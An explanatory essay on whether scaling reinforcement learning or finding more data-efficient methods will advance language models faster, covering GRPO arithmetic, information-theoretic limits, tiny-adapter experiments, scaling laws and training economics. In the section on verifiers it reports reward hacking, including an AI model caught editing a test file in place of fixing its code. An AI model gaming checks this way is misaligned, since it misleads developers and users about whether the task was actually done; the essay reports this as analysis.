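# Scaling reinforcement learning or finding data-efficient methods: which will advance language models faster, and what laboratories have reason to choose

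## What is being scaled, and what would a data-efficient method change?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system through scored practice. A language model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Since late 2024, the companies that build language models have relied on RL for much of their progress in mathematics, programming and long computer-based tasks. A model seems to need far more practice than a person does to reach the same skill. A laboratory can accept that and pay for more attempts (RL scaling), or it can look for a method that improves the model more with each attempt (a data-efficient method).

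### Pretraining, and then practice

Pretraining comes first. The software runs through a very large body of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. The software then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. In *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Cameron Wolfe gives the usual estimate of the computing power, or compute, this takes as about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two for the prediction and four for the adjustment. The resulting base model has absorbed a very wide range of facts and styles, but it is not yet much good at working through a hard problem to a correct answer.

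In pretraining, the model is corrected on every token. Reinforcement learning gives much less feedback, as the philosopher Toby Ord stresses in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), because the model may write thousands of tokens before it receives a single score.

One step of RL runs as follows. The software draws a task, say a competition problem whose answer is a whole number. The model makes several rollouts, each a complete attempt from prompt to final answer. The rollouts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. A verifier scores each one. The software then works out which small change to the parameters would make the tokens of the better rollouts more probable and those of the worse ones less probable, makes that change, and draws the next task. (In practice it handles a batch of tasks at once.)

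The verifier can be simple. For the model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek required the final answer to a mathematics problem to appear in a fixed place, such as a box, where a rule could compare it with the known solution. For programming problems, it ran the model's code against test cases. DeepSeek did not use learned judges, which are neural networks trained to grade answers, for reasoning tasks because it had observed that they are open to reward hacking, in which the model gets a high score without doing the task. Fixed tests have the same weakness. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Dylan Patel and AJ, 2025) mentions that an outside evaluator caught Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet editing the test file instead of fixing its code. Where no rule can check the answer, as with writing or strategy, developers often have another model grade it against a written rubric.

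An environment consists of a task, the software in which the model acts, and the verifier. For a mathematics problem, that is little more than a question and an answer key, but practical work requires much more. Kantrowitz (2026) explains in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that to train a model to use banking websites, developers build a working imitation that allows for almost every step a user could take. An industry has grown up to supply these imitations.

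### One update, with numbers

The RL algorithm determines how far each rollout moves the parameters. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict how well a rollout will go, and judges the rollout against that prediction. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the second model and compares each rollout with the average of its group. Wolfe calls GRPO the most common algorithm for large-scale RL on reasoning models, at least in published research. It is less clear what the biggest laboratories run internally, though Patel and AJ expected them to stay with private variants of PPO.

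GRPO gives each rollout an advantage, a number that sets the direction and strength of its pull:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of rollout $i$ and $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, and two are correct and score 1 while the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25. The standard deviation, in the version that *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives in full, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero, and training moves the model strongly towards each success and weakly away from each failure. The choice of scores hardly matters, since +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one would give the same advantages.

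The same arithmetic for other groups of eight:

| Correct attempts | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success or a rare failure has a large effect on training. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong.

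In the top and bottom rows, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so software adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The laboratory has paid for eight rollouts whose scores contribute nothing to the update. This happens often with hard tasks. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries will fail all eight attempts about 92% of the time. With sixteen attempts, it will fail them all about 85% of the time.

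Easy tasks also stop providing a training signal as the model improves. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, found that the share of problems on which every attempt was correct rose during training. It kept drawing problems, discarding those with all-right or all-wrong attempts, until the batch was full. Adding this filter to several other fixes raised the score on the AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, from 42% to 50%, the largest single gain in the series. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that the filter discards hard problems at the edge of the model's ability and proposes making more attempts at them instead, so both methods need extra attempts to get a usable signal.

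A second source of waste is that GRPO, in its usual form, gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If a successful attempt of ten thousand tokens includes a long detour, the detour gets the same +1.73 as the good steps. Training can distinguish the two only over many rollouts, in which the detour appears in failures as well as successes.

The update also compares each token's new probability with its old one and removes the incentive to move the ratio beyond a set range. With the common setting of 0.2, the incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.01 ends at 0.012. *DAPO* raised the upper limit because it held back unlikely tokens, which made the model less likely to try something new.

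### From o1 to the main line of progress

Reinforcement learning was used to train the systems that mastered Go well before anyone applied it to chatbots. But according to Ord, language models improved from 2018 to 2023 mainly through larger pretraining runs, with compute growing about a millionfold between OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-4.

The change became public on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that the company's earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME and that o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. The post also reported that accuracy kept rising with more RL and with more time to reason, but it gave almost no detail about how to achieve this.

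DeepSeek published much of that information in January 2025. It trained its experimental model R1-Zero by applying RL directly to the base model, without first training it to imitate human-written solutions. Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts. Accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Reproducing this from the published description was harder than it looked. The first attempt in *DAPO*, which used plain GRPO on a smaller base model, reached 30%, while DeepSeek had reported 47% for that same smaller model.

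Other developers soon followed, and by the end of 2025 nearly every major laboratory had models with reasoning (Willison, 2025). Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quoted, called RL with verifiers the "de facto new major stage" of training. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, attributed the major capability gains of the preceding months to growing RL compute. In November 2026, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that the full post-training process was moving out of reach for outside researchers because of the resources it demands, as pretraining was at the start of 2023.

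### Efficient in what?

Data efficiency, which many authors call sample efficiency, is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Compute efficiency is how little computing power it needs. Financial cost depends on both, as well as on the price of chips, how well the software uses them, and what people charge to write the tasks. People arguing about RL often switch between these three measures.

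"Data" here can mean distinct questions or attempts at answering them. R1-Zero's run went through its questions 1.6 times, which implies roughly 200,000 distinct questions, but it made 5.3 million attempts at them. OpenAI described o1's training as "highly data-efficient" without giving a figure. If it was counting questions, that could well be true even of a method that makes many attempts at each. Patel and AJ make this point about Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family. One of its RL stages used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs, but finding pairs of the right difficulty took extensive filtering and repeated runs of the model. They conclude that RL is arguably efficient in data but certainly inefficient in compute.

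GRPO makes this kind of trade. It saves the memory and compute that a second model would need, but developers often draw far more samples per question. *DAPO* reports surpassing DeepSeek's result with half the training steps, but each step is one parameter update, and the count excludes the rollouts that the filter discarded.

Training can become cheaper without reducing the amount of practice a model needs. In *PocketRL*, Du (2026) reports training a competitive seven-billion-parameter model on a single RTX 5090 graphics card in under eight hours for $4.71, less than 9% of the cost of comparable models. The saving comes from storing the training data structures more compactly, which cuts memory use by 84%. This helps anyone with a small budget, but neither of Du's two techniques helps the model learn more from each attempt.

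### Where the learning happens

The learning described so far happens in training, where the developer changes the model's parameters before release and pays once for a model that millions of people then use. A model can also learn within a session while its parameters stay fixed. For example, it reads a company's code, tries a fix, sees the error message and does better on the next try. This in-context learning disappears when the session ends unless someone saves notes. In a third kind, called learning from deployment or continual learning, the developer updates the parameters using what the model encountered in use. Current products largely lack it. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, points out that praising a chatbot for a good answer does not change its parameters. One obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of new training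 to overwrite what a network has already learned.

Much of the disagreement about data efficiency is over which of these matters. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives the optimists' case before arguing against it. On this view, training may be extremely wasteful, but its cost is spread over billions of sessions. For the user, only the speed of learning within a session matters, and more RL seems to improve it. A model that could one day hold six months of experience on a job in its working context might never need to update its parameters.

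Patel doubts that this is enough. He estimates that 30 to 50% of a laboratory's compute goes to serving users, and that almost none of this use improves the model. He also lists skills for which nobody can stage thousands of identical attempts, such as winning a court case or building a company. If he is right, a data-efficient method would not only make existing training cheaper but also let models learn from scarce, one-time experiences. If the optimists are right, skills from repeatable tasks will carry over to that kind of work anyway, and the new method would mostly save money. Patel calls this an open empirical question.

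### What "outpace" could mean

Serious people disagree about whether scaling is enough. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* found little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working, but reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, think it won't suffice and the field needs new ideas. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that continual learning may be easier than it looks. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) sees a tension between expecting human-like learners soon and supporting the current build-up of RL, because he thinks training on verifiable outcomes is a dead end if such learners are close.

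The disagreement is partly about facts and partly the result of confusing two questions, which the following sections discuss separately. The first is whether, over the next few years, a laboratory will gain more capability per extra dollar spent on RL or on research into data-efficient methods. The second is whether scaled RL will automate most office work, or AI research itself, before anyone finds a much more data-efficient method.

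The answers could easily differ. Scaling might be the better investment every year and still leave models unable to do most office work when somebody finds the new method. Research might have the higher expected return, because one success would be worth so much, and still succeed later than scaling because successes are rare. Which arrives first also depends on what counts as "much more". A method that halves the number of rollouts would help but change little, whereas a model that learned a trade from a few months of ordinary work would change a great deal.

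## How much data does reinforcement learning need?

In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord estimates that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less from an hour of RL than from an hour of pretraining. His reason is that pretraining corrects the model at every token, while RL gives it a single score at the end of each attempt.

### What a pass or fail can carry

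Information theory measures a message by how surprising it is. One bit is the information in a fair coin toss. If a model passes a task with probability $p$, a pass/fail score carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, where the first term comes from the passes and the second from the failures. At a 50% success rate this is exactly 1, the most that a pass/fail score can carry. At 1%, a pass would be worth 6.6 bits, but it comes only once in a hundred attempts, and each failure is worth about 0.01. The average is 0.08 bits.

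The curve is symmetrical, so a task that the model passes 99% of the time also gives 0.08 bits. Ord points out that this could be a problem when users need reliability above 99%, because the model may have to practise tasks it already does well. GRPO gets even less information than the formula allows. Eight failures in a row on a task with a 1% pass rate would give an ideal learner about 0.12 bits, but GRPO gets no information from them.

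For pretraining, Ord starts with the roughly 16 bits needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 if all tokens are equally likely. Because some tokens are far more common than others, the figure falls to about 11. Once a model can use the preceding text to predict the next token, only about 3 bits per token remain to be learned. As a check, he divides GPT-4's estimated storage (10¹² parameters of about 30 bits each) by its estimated 10¹³ training tokens and again gets 3. This check is weak support, because a parameter's size in memory doesn't show how much learned information it holds.

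The table divides those 3 bits by what a pass/fail score gives per token of rollout:

| Length of rollout | 50% success | 10% success | 1% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 3,000 times less | 6,400 times less | 37,000 times less |
| 10,000 tokens | 30,000 | 64,000 | 370,000 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 3 million | 6.4 million | 37 million |

Ord's range roughly matches the 50% column. The middle row is well supported, since DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem in its first version and about 23,000 in the next. The bottom row is closer to a guess. The evaluation group METR allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens for each long software task it tested, and Ord supposes that about a million output tokens would be typical. The large laboratories don't usually publish the lengths they train on.

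Even on a short task, RL provides very little information if the model's starting success rate is low. Suppose the answer is a single word, to which the model gives a probability of 0.1%. Pretraining reveals the word, which provides about 10 bits of information. An RL attempt reveals only whether the model's guess was right, which provides 0.011 bits on average, nearly 900 times less.

The table also doesn't account for the extra hardware time needed to generate a token rather than process an existing one. A model can process a given text in parallel but has to write its own one token at a time, which uses the hardware much less efficiently. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) counts this as a second inefficiency, in addition to the small amount of information in the training signal.

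Ord stresses that all these figures are ceilings, so a model may learn less in either kind of training. Developers can also raise the RL ceiling. A score with many levels carries more information than a pass or fail, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. Comments in words can carry even more. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a learner guessing how a coin will land. The word "miss" rules out fewer possibilities than a comment that the guess was too optimistic and the coin seems to favour tails.

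### Why so few bits go so far

According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, strong gains from RL can appear after as few as ten training steps. Pretraining shows no visible improvement after so few steps. With R1-Zero's 512 rollouts per step, ten steps produce 5,120 scores, which carry at most 5,120 bits, about as much as 640 characters of plain text. If the number of bits were all that mattered, RL should barely work with so little data.

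The post offers an explanation, labeled speculative, that all of RL's bits are about the task. Most corrections in pretraining concern details that don't affect whether the model can solve a problem, such as which of two synonyms an author preferred. Ord similarly concedes that success or failure is nearly always relevant, whereas the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth very little.

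This has some support beyond the general success of RL. A developer can collect a model's own successful rollouts and train the model to predict them token by token (supervised fine-tuning). The post reports that this does worse than RL, although by a simple count of bits it should easily do better, because every token gives a signal.

Another test is to measure how much storage the results of RL need. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* did this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the model's own parameters fixed. For each large parameter matrix, LoRA trains two thin matrices and adds their product to the original. Their shorter dimension, called the rank, limits how much they can store. If RL delivers as little information as Ord calculates, rank 1 should be enough.

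The company trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 competition mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the run could provide at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 add-on for this model has 3 million parameters. Training only the add-on produced the same accuracy as training all eight billion parameters, within measurement noise. In a larger run on harder problems, using an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, small add-ons and full training had almost identical learning curves. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, low-rank add-ons fell behind full training once they ran out of capacity.

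Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, shrank the add-on much further. Their version steers the model along directions already present in its parameters, and the smallest useful version they highlight has 13 trainable numbers, or 26 bytes. Training those 13 numbers with RL raised a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 numbers reached 83% and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL.

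The headline gain probably overstates what the model learned. Another table in the paper, using a baseline from a different team's work, lists the same model at 88.2% on the same test before training, so some of the improvement may come from prompts and answer formats. Morris and colleagues also note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining, and Llama needed more parameters than Qwen to reach any given level of performance.

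The results on harder tests are more convincing. Across six mathematics benchmarks, training all 7.6 billion parameters raised the average from 40.3% to 55.2%, and training just 196 parameters recovered 87% of that gain. But with a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, full training raised the average further, from 37.2% to 59.5%, and training 196 parameters recovered only 29% of the gain. Larger gains from RL seem to require training more parameters.

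Even a small add-on can take a lot of practice to train. The GSM8K run went through 7,500 problems three times with four attempts at each, or 90,000 rollouts, to set 13 numbers that take up 208 bits. The scores from those rollouts could carry tens of thousands of bits, even at high success rates. So at least in this case, RL wasn't limited by how much information the scores could carry, and most of the practice went into finding the right small change.

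*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) provides further evidence for this. They first trained a four-billion-parameter model with RL and an ordinary LoRA add-on, then used it to teach a copy with a tiny add-on by giving feedback on each token. The copy kept 84 to 97% of the first model's accuracy and was about 14,800 times more compressible. The tiny add-on could also learn the skill directly through RL, but more slowly, earning rewards about 10% lower on average after the same number of steps.

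Zhu and colleagues mainly wanted to prove that the skill applies to new problems. An update this small can't hold the answers to hundreds of thousands of training questions, so high accuracy on those questions must largely reflect something more general. They use this argument to derive a guaranteed minimum accuracy on unseen questions, 9 to 51% above the base model's. The guarantee holds only for questions of the same kind as those in training, and nobody has shown that such tiny updates work as well in the largest models.

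All these experiments started from a model that could already do some of the work. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* acknowledges that RL couldn't teach a language from scratch, though it can reach skills that are a few bits away from the base model. Developers therefore often add a stage of "mid-training" between pretraining and RL, in which they train the model on many examples of the behaviour they want. Ord suspects that because RL provides so little information, models will excel at what they practised and gain little elsewhere.

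So RL can work with little data because pretraining has already supplied most of the knowledge the model needs. The pretraining text should therefore count towards RL's data needs, and by that measure models need far more data than people do.

### A lifetime of words

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million by adulthood, which is consistent with sixteen waking hours a day for eighteen years (210 million). He puts the training data of a frontier model at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. That is 50,000 times the person's total at 10 trillion tokens, and 500,000 times at 100 trillion. Patel describes the gap as "close to a million fold", which would require about 200 trillion tokens. He also counts one word as one token, when a word usually takes slightly more, so the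 true ratios are somewhat lower, though still at least in the tens of thousands.

Patel sees the same gap in physical skills. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even counting the teenager's sixteen years of earlier experience, Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed a thousand to ten thousand times more data.

He thinks RL is just as wasteful. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, but he writes that GRPO has the model make hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task. Published runs use fewer attempts. R1-Zero made about 26 per question, the Llama run at Thinking Machines Lab made 32 per pass through the problems, and the GSM8K run made 12 in total. The large laboratories may well use more on hard tasks.

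A rough comparison suggests that language models and people differ much less in how much they practice than in how much they read, at least in mathematics. A hypothetical student who solved twenty problems a day for ten years would solve 73,000. R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts, about 70 times as many, and ended up better at the AIME than all but a few students.

### Would a larger model need less data?

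Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain is very large. Patel counts 100 trillion synapses, the connections between brain cells, against roughly 5 trillion parameters in a frontier model. If a synapse is worth about one parameter, perhaps the gap will close as models grow. Patel argues that it won't, and the reason can be worked out from a formula known as the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers fitted to several hundred training runs in 2022:

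$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the added loss from having a finite model, and the third is the added loss from having finite data. The fitted exponents are $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$.

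Pretraining compute is proportional to $N \times D$, so with a fixed budget a model that is 1% larger gets 1% less data. At the best split, a small shift in either direction gains as much from one term as it loses from the other, which means

$$a\,\frac{A}{N^{a}} = b\,\frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

The model term is therefore $b/a \approx 0.82$ times the data term, and together they come to 1.82 times the data term. Now let the model grow without limit. Its term disappears, and the data term alone can rise to 1.82 times its old value before the loss is back where it was. If $D'$ is the smaller amount of data that gives this result, then

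$$\frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/b} = 1.82^{\,3.57} \approx 8.5$$

An infinitely large model would need 8.5 times less data, close to Patel's figure of about 10. A model 20 times larger, which would match his count of synapses, would need about 4.5 times less. Both reductions are far smaller than a factor of 50,000.

The result doesn't depend on $A$, $B$, $E$ or the original model's size. It also isn't very sensitive to the exponents. If both were 0.35, the saving would be a factor of 7.2. If the exponents were equal, they would have to be as low as 0.064 for unlimited model size to reduce the data needed by a factor of 50,000.

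The saving depends more on how the original model was trained. The derivation assumes that developers split its compute optimally between size and text, but they often train a smaller model on much more text because it is cheaper to run. Increasing the size of such a model saves more data. If it was trained on ten times the optimal amount of text for its size, an infinitely large model could match it with about 29 times less text. That saving is still more than a thousand times too small.

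The formula also has to hold far outside the range in which anyone has tested it, and it describes only one family of networks, trained in one way on mostly new text. A different learning method could have different exponents. Patel concludes that this is true of people, whose learning follows a different curve.

A more serious weakness is that the formula holds the loss constant, and loss is a poor measure for comparing models with people. Even the language models of 2022 were better than humans at predicting the next token. People become competent without reaching a frontier model's loss, so the formula can't show how much text a huge model would need to become as capable as an adult. Skill may also improve unevenly as loss falls, and a modest fall could greatly increase how quickly a model picks up new tasks. The derivation makes it unlikely that size alone will close the gap, but doesn't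 rule it out.

### Is the comparison fair?

A common objection is that people don't start from nothing, because hundreds of millions of years of evolution may have been our pretraining. Patel replies that the genome is too small to store the result. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes (its three billion letters would take 0.75 gigabytes at two bits each), while the parameters of a frontier model take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings and goals for learning, and that each person still learns from scratch.

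This seems right about facts and vocabulary, which no genome could hold. But a small amount of well-chosen structure can greatly reduce how much experience a learner needs, as the 13-parameter result indirectly suggests. A baby may be born with curiosity, an interest in faces and a tendency to divide the world into objects. If that is why people learn so quickly, the advantage is real and might be copied, though recreating what evolution produced could take a lot of compute.

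Others object that words are a small part of what a child takes in. A child's eyes send the brain roughly 12 million bits per second, not counting the overlap between the two eyes, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits over the 200 million waking seconds before age twelve. A text collection of 40 trillion tokens, at 4 bits each, holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this count, the child has received 15 times more data than the model, rather than 50,000 times less.

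Patel answers that people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent as anyone else, so all that sensory data can't be what makes humans smart. Blindness is strong evidence for this because vision accounts for nearly all the bits in the estimate, but it doesn't show that the senses are irrelevant, since a blind child still hears, touches and moves around. His argument that deaf people who sign take in far fewer than 200 million words is less convincing, because a child who grows up among signers is surrounded by language all day. As with RL, we learn little from a count of raw bits until someone works out which of them are useful.

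Some researchers go further and think most of the gap comes from comparing unlike things. A person learning to drive already knows how objects move, what a road is for and what other people are likely to do. Such knowledge matters a great deal even in simple tasks. When experimenters redrew a platform video game so that players could no longer recognise its objects, ladders and hazards, the time people needed to finish it rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. A self-driving car's network also has to be small enough to run on the car's computer, and a small model needs more data to reach the same level.

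On this view, the gap is also partly a choice. Text has been cheap, so developers have had little reason to get the most out of each page. Training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on an equal amount of new text, but new text usually costs less. Most of the more ambitious ways to reuse data, such as learning a simulation of the world and practising inside it, replace data with extra compute.

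These points explain much of the most extreme ratios, but not the whole gap. If prior experience fully explained it, it should be possible to train a general learning program on the equivalent of eighteen years of watching videos and exploring virtual worlds, and then teach it to drive in thirty hours. Nobody has done this. Defenders of the view can reply that such a system would be too large for a car, or that it lacks only a few known ingredients, but these replies are still predictions.

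The remaining objection is that we may be comparing the wrong kinds of learning. Perhaps pretraining corresponds to evolution and childhood together, and learning in context corresponds to an adult learning something new. Models look far better in that comparison. A model can often use a programming library that wasn't in its training data correctly after reading the documentation once, and it can adopt the conventions of an unfamiliar codebase within a session. Few people could do either as quickly.

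Patel reasonably replies that the difference persists after pretraining. Laboratories pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and grading rubrics for models already trained on most of the internet, whereas an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors. If the models could learn these skills just from instructions, laboratories could avoid this expense. His examples include specialists hired for a fairly ordinary skill, converting old documents into polished Word files.

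The spending doesn't prove that models can't learn such tasks in context. A company that sells a model to millions of people may prefer to train a skill into it once, and to make that skill more reliable than instructions would. A fair test would give a person and a model the same few weeks of an unfamiliar job, with the same documents and corrections, and compare their performance at the end. The ratio of 50,000 or more can't predict the result, because it mostly measures how much text a model needs before it starts the job.

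## Why might scaling a wasteful method still be the cheaper choice?

A laboratory can run as many copies of a trained model as its hardware allows, so even a very expensive training run can cost little per use. *The data black hole at the center of AI* illustrates this with an imaginary programmer who has to read every public repository on GitHub before becoming competent. Nobody would pay to train such a person, who could work on only one project at a time, but a model that needed the same training could be well worth the cost because its copies could work on many projects at once.

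### Paying once for a skill

Suppose a skill costs $C$ to train, each use of it brings in $v$, and each use costs $c$ to run. After $n$ uses the laboratory has earned $n(v - c)$ and spent $C$, so training pays if

$$n > \frac{C}{v - c}$$

To take an illustrative case, let the skill cost $1 billion to train, and let customers pay $1 for a use that costs 20 cents to run. The laboratory breaks even at 1.25 billion uses. Now imagine a learner a thousand times more efficient, and suppose that its training bill falls in proportion, to $1 million. The table gives the training cost per use for each learner:

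| Number of uses | Wasteful learner | Efficient learner |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100,000 | $100 |
| 1 million | $1,000 | $1 |
| 1 billion | $1 | 0.1 cents |
| 10 billion | 10 cents | 0.01 cents |

At 10 billion uses sold for one dollar each, the thousandfold improvement saves just under 10 cents per use, and the wasteful laboratory still makes a $7 billion profit. At 10,000 uses, the wasteful laboratory would have to charge over $100,000 per use to cover its costs.

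The small saving per use is a little misleading, because the total saving is $999 million in every row. A laboratory that trained a hundred such skills would save almost $100 billion. The argument therefore shows that a laboratory can waste a great deal of training and still make money, but not that an efficient learner would be worth little. The efficient learner would also break even at 1.25 million uses, so many skills would become worth training for the first time.

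The argument works best for tasks that many customers share. Patel thinks much of the everyday work of software engineers, analysts and accountants is like this, and he takes the laboratories' fast-growing revenue as a sign that training for common tasks is very valuable. Training people is expensive too, and the expense recurs with each new person. The blogger Zvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025), gives the example of an American doctor, who needs a college degree, four years of medical school and about four years of subsidised residency.

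### A safe return against a long shot

Scaling is also easier to plan. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), Sutskever says companies love it because it is a "very low-risk way" to invest, whereas with research they can only tell good people to come up with something. He was talking about pretraining, where developers could predict the gain from a larger run. It is less clear how predictable the gains from RL are, as the next section discusses, but a laboratory extending a recipe that already works can at least extrapolate from its earlier results.

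A simple test compares the two. Suppose a research programme costs $R$, has a probability $p$ of success, and would be worth $V$ if it succeeded. Its expected value is $pV$, so it is worth funding only if $pV > R$. It also has to beat the same money spent on scaling. If a dollar of scaling returns $s$ dollars, this second condition is

$$p > \frac{sR}{V}$$

For a realistic $R$, take the $3 billion that Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). The other numbers here are invented, including a return of $1.50 on each dollar of scaling:

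| Value of success | Chance needed to cover the cost | Chance needed to beat scaling |
|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | 10% | 15% |
| $300 billion | 1% | 1.5% |
| $3 trillion | 0.1% | 0.15% |

If success is worth $300 billion, someone who puts the chance at 5% should fund the programme, and someone who puts it at 0.5% should not. Nobody can measure the chance of success well enough to say which of them is right, because there have been few similar attempts and people interpret those differently. Patel has argued that o1 took two years to appear after GPT-4, although the idea behind it looks simple, so harder ideas should take longer. Zvi thinks that building o1 took about four months, and that most of the two years was spent coming up with the idea and committing to it. He also quotes Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who suspects that the lack of continual learning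 is the sort of limitation that lasts until someone finds a trick.

$V$ is hard to estimate too, partly because rivals may copy a successful method. It also depends on what kind of improvement the research finds. Sutskever discusses value functions, which judge an attempt before it ends, as PPO's second model does. He expects them to make RL more efficient, but thinks RL could do the same things without them, only more slowly. The value of such an improvement is mostly the compute and time it saves. He sees a more fundamental problem in how much worse models generalise than people, and a method that fixed this could be worth far more than the training bill.

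The test also treats research as a single bet, but a laboratory can usually fund it in stages. It can spend $10 million on small experiments, drop the ones that fail and risk larger sums only on the rest, though this will miss a few ideas that work only at large scale. And a better method would make the computers bought for scaling more productive. So it makes sense to fund some research even if $p$ is low, and the argument for scaling is about where most of the money should go.

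Sutskever himself thinks the balance has shifted towards research. He told Patel that he doesn't believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. If he is right, $s$ is falling, and research can be the better investment even with a lower chance of success than before.

### The Bitter Lesson

Much of the confidence in scaling comes from past experience, and the source usually cited is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL, reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that can use more computation had been the most effective by a large margin. He attributes this to computation getting steadily cheaper. Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have today's computers, so they build their own knowledge of the subject into their methods. This helps only for a while, and eventually a more general method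 with far more computing power overtakes theirs.

His first example is chess, where the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Search succeeded again in Go twenty years later, combined with self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the American military research agency, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks displaced methods that searched for edges and simple shapes.

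This seems to favour scaling RL, a general method that can use almost any amount of compute. But trying to copy the way people learn looks a lot like the mistake Sutton warns about, which is building in "how we think we think".

But Sutton does not support language models. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), he says it is an interesting question whether they are a case of the bitter lesson. They use massive computation, but they also take in a great deal of human knowledge, and the internet has a limited supply of it. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. If that happens, language models will be another example of a method that relied on human knowledge and was overtaken.

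In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025), Patel reads Sutton's "bitter lesson" as recommending techniques that make the most effective use of compute as it grows, not those that simply use more. By that standard, a model that learns nothing while it serves users is a poor use of compute. Even RL environments depend on people, who build each one to teach a chosen skill. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026) adds that chess and Go were unusual because a program can generate its own games, whereas text has to come from people. On this account, scaling has made language models more dependent on handcrafted knowledge, since developers now collect hundreds of examples for each pattern, much as early AI researchers wrote hundreds of rules by hand.

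Sutton's explanation of the bitter lesson depends on the falling price of computation, but a lawyer who writes practice tasks doesn't get cheaper every year. This is a serious problem for anyone who cites the lesson in favour of today's RL. If expert labour is what limits RL, cheaper chips won't help much unless models learn to build good environments for themselves, in which case they will help a great deal.

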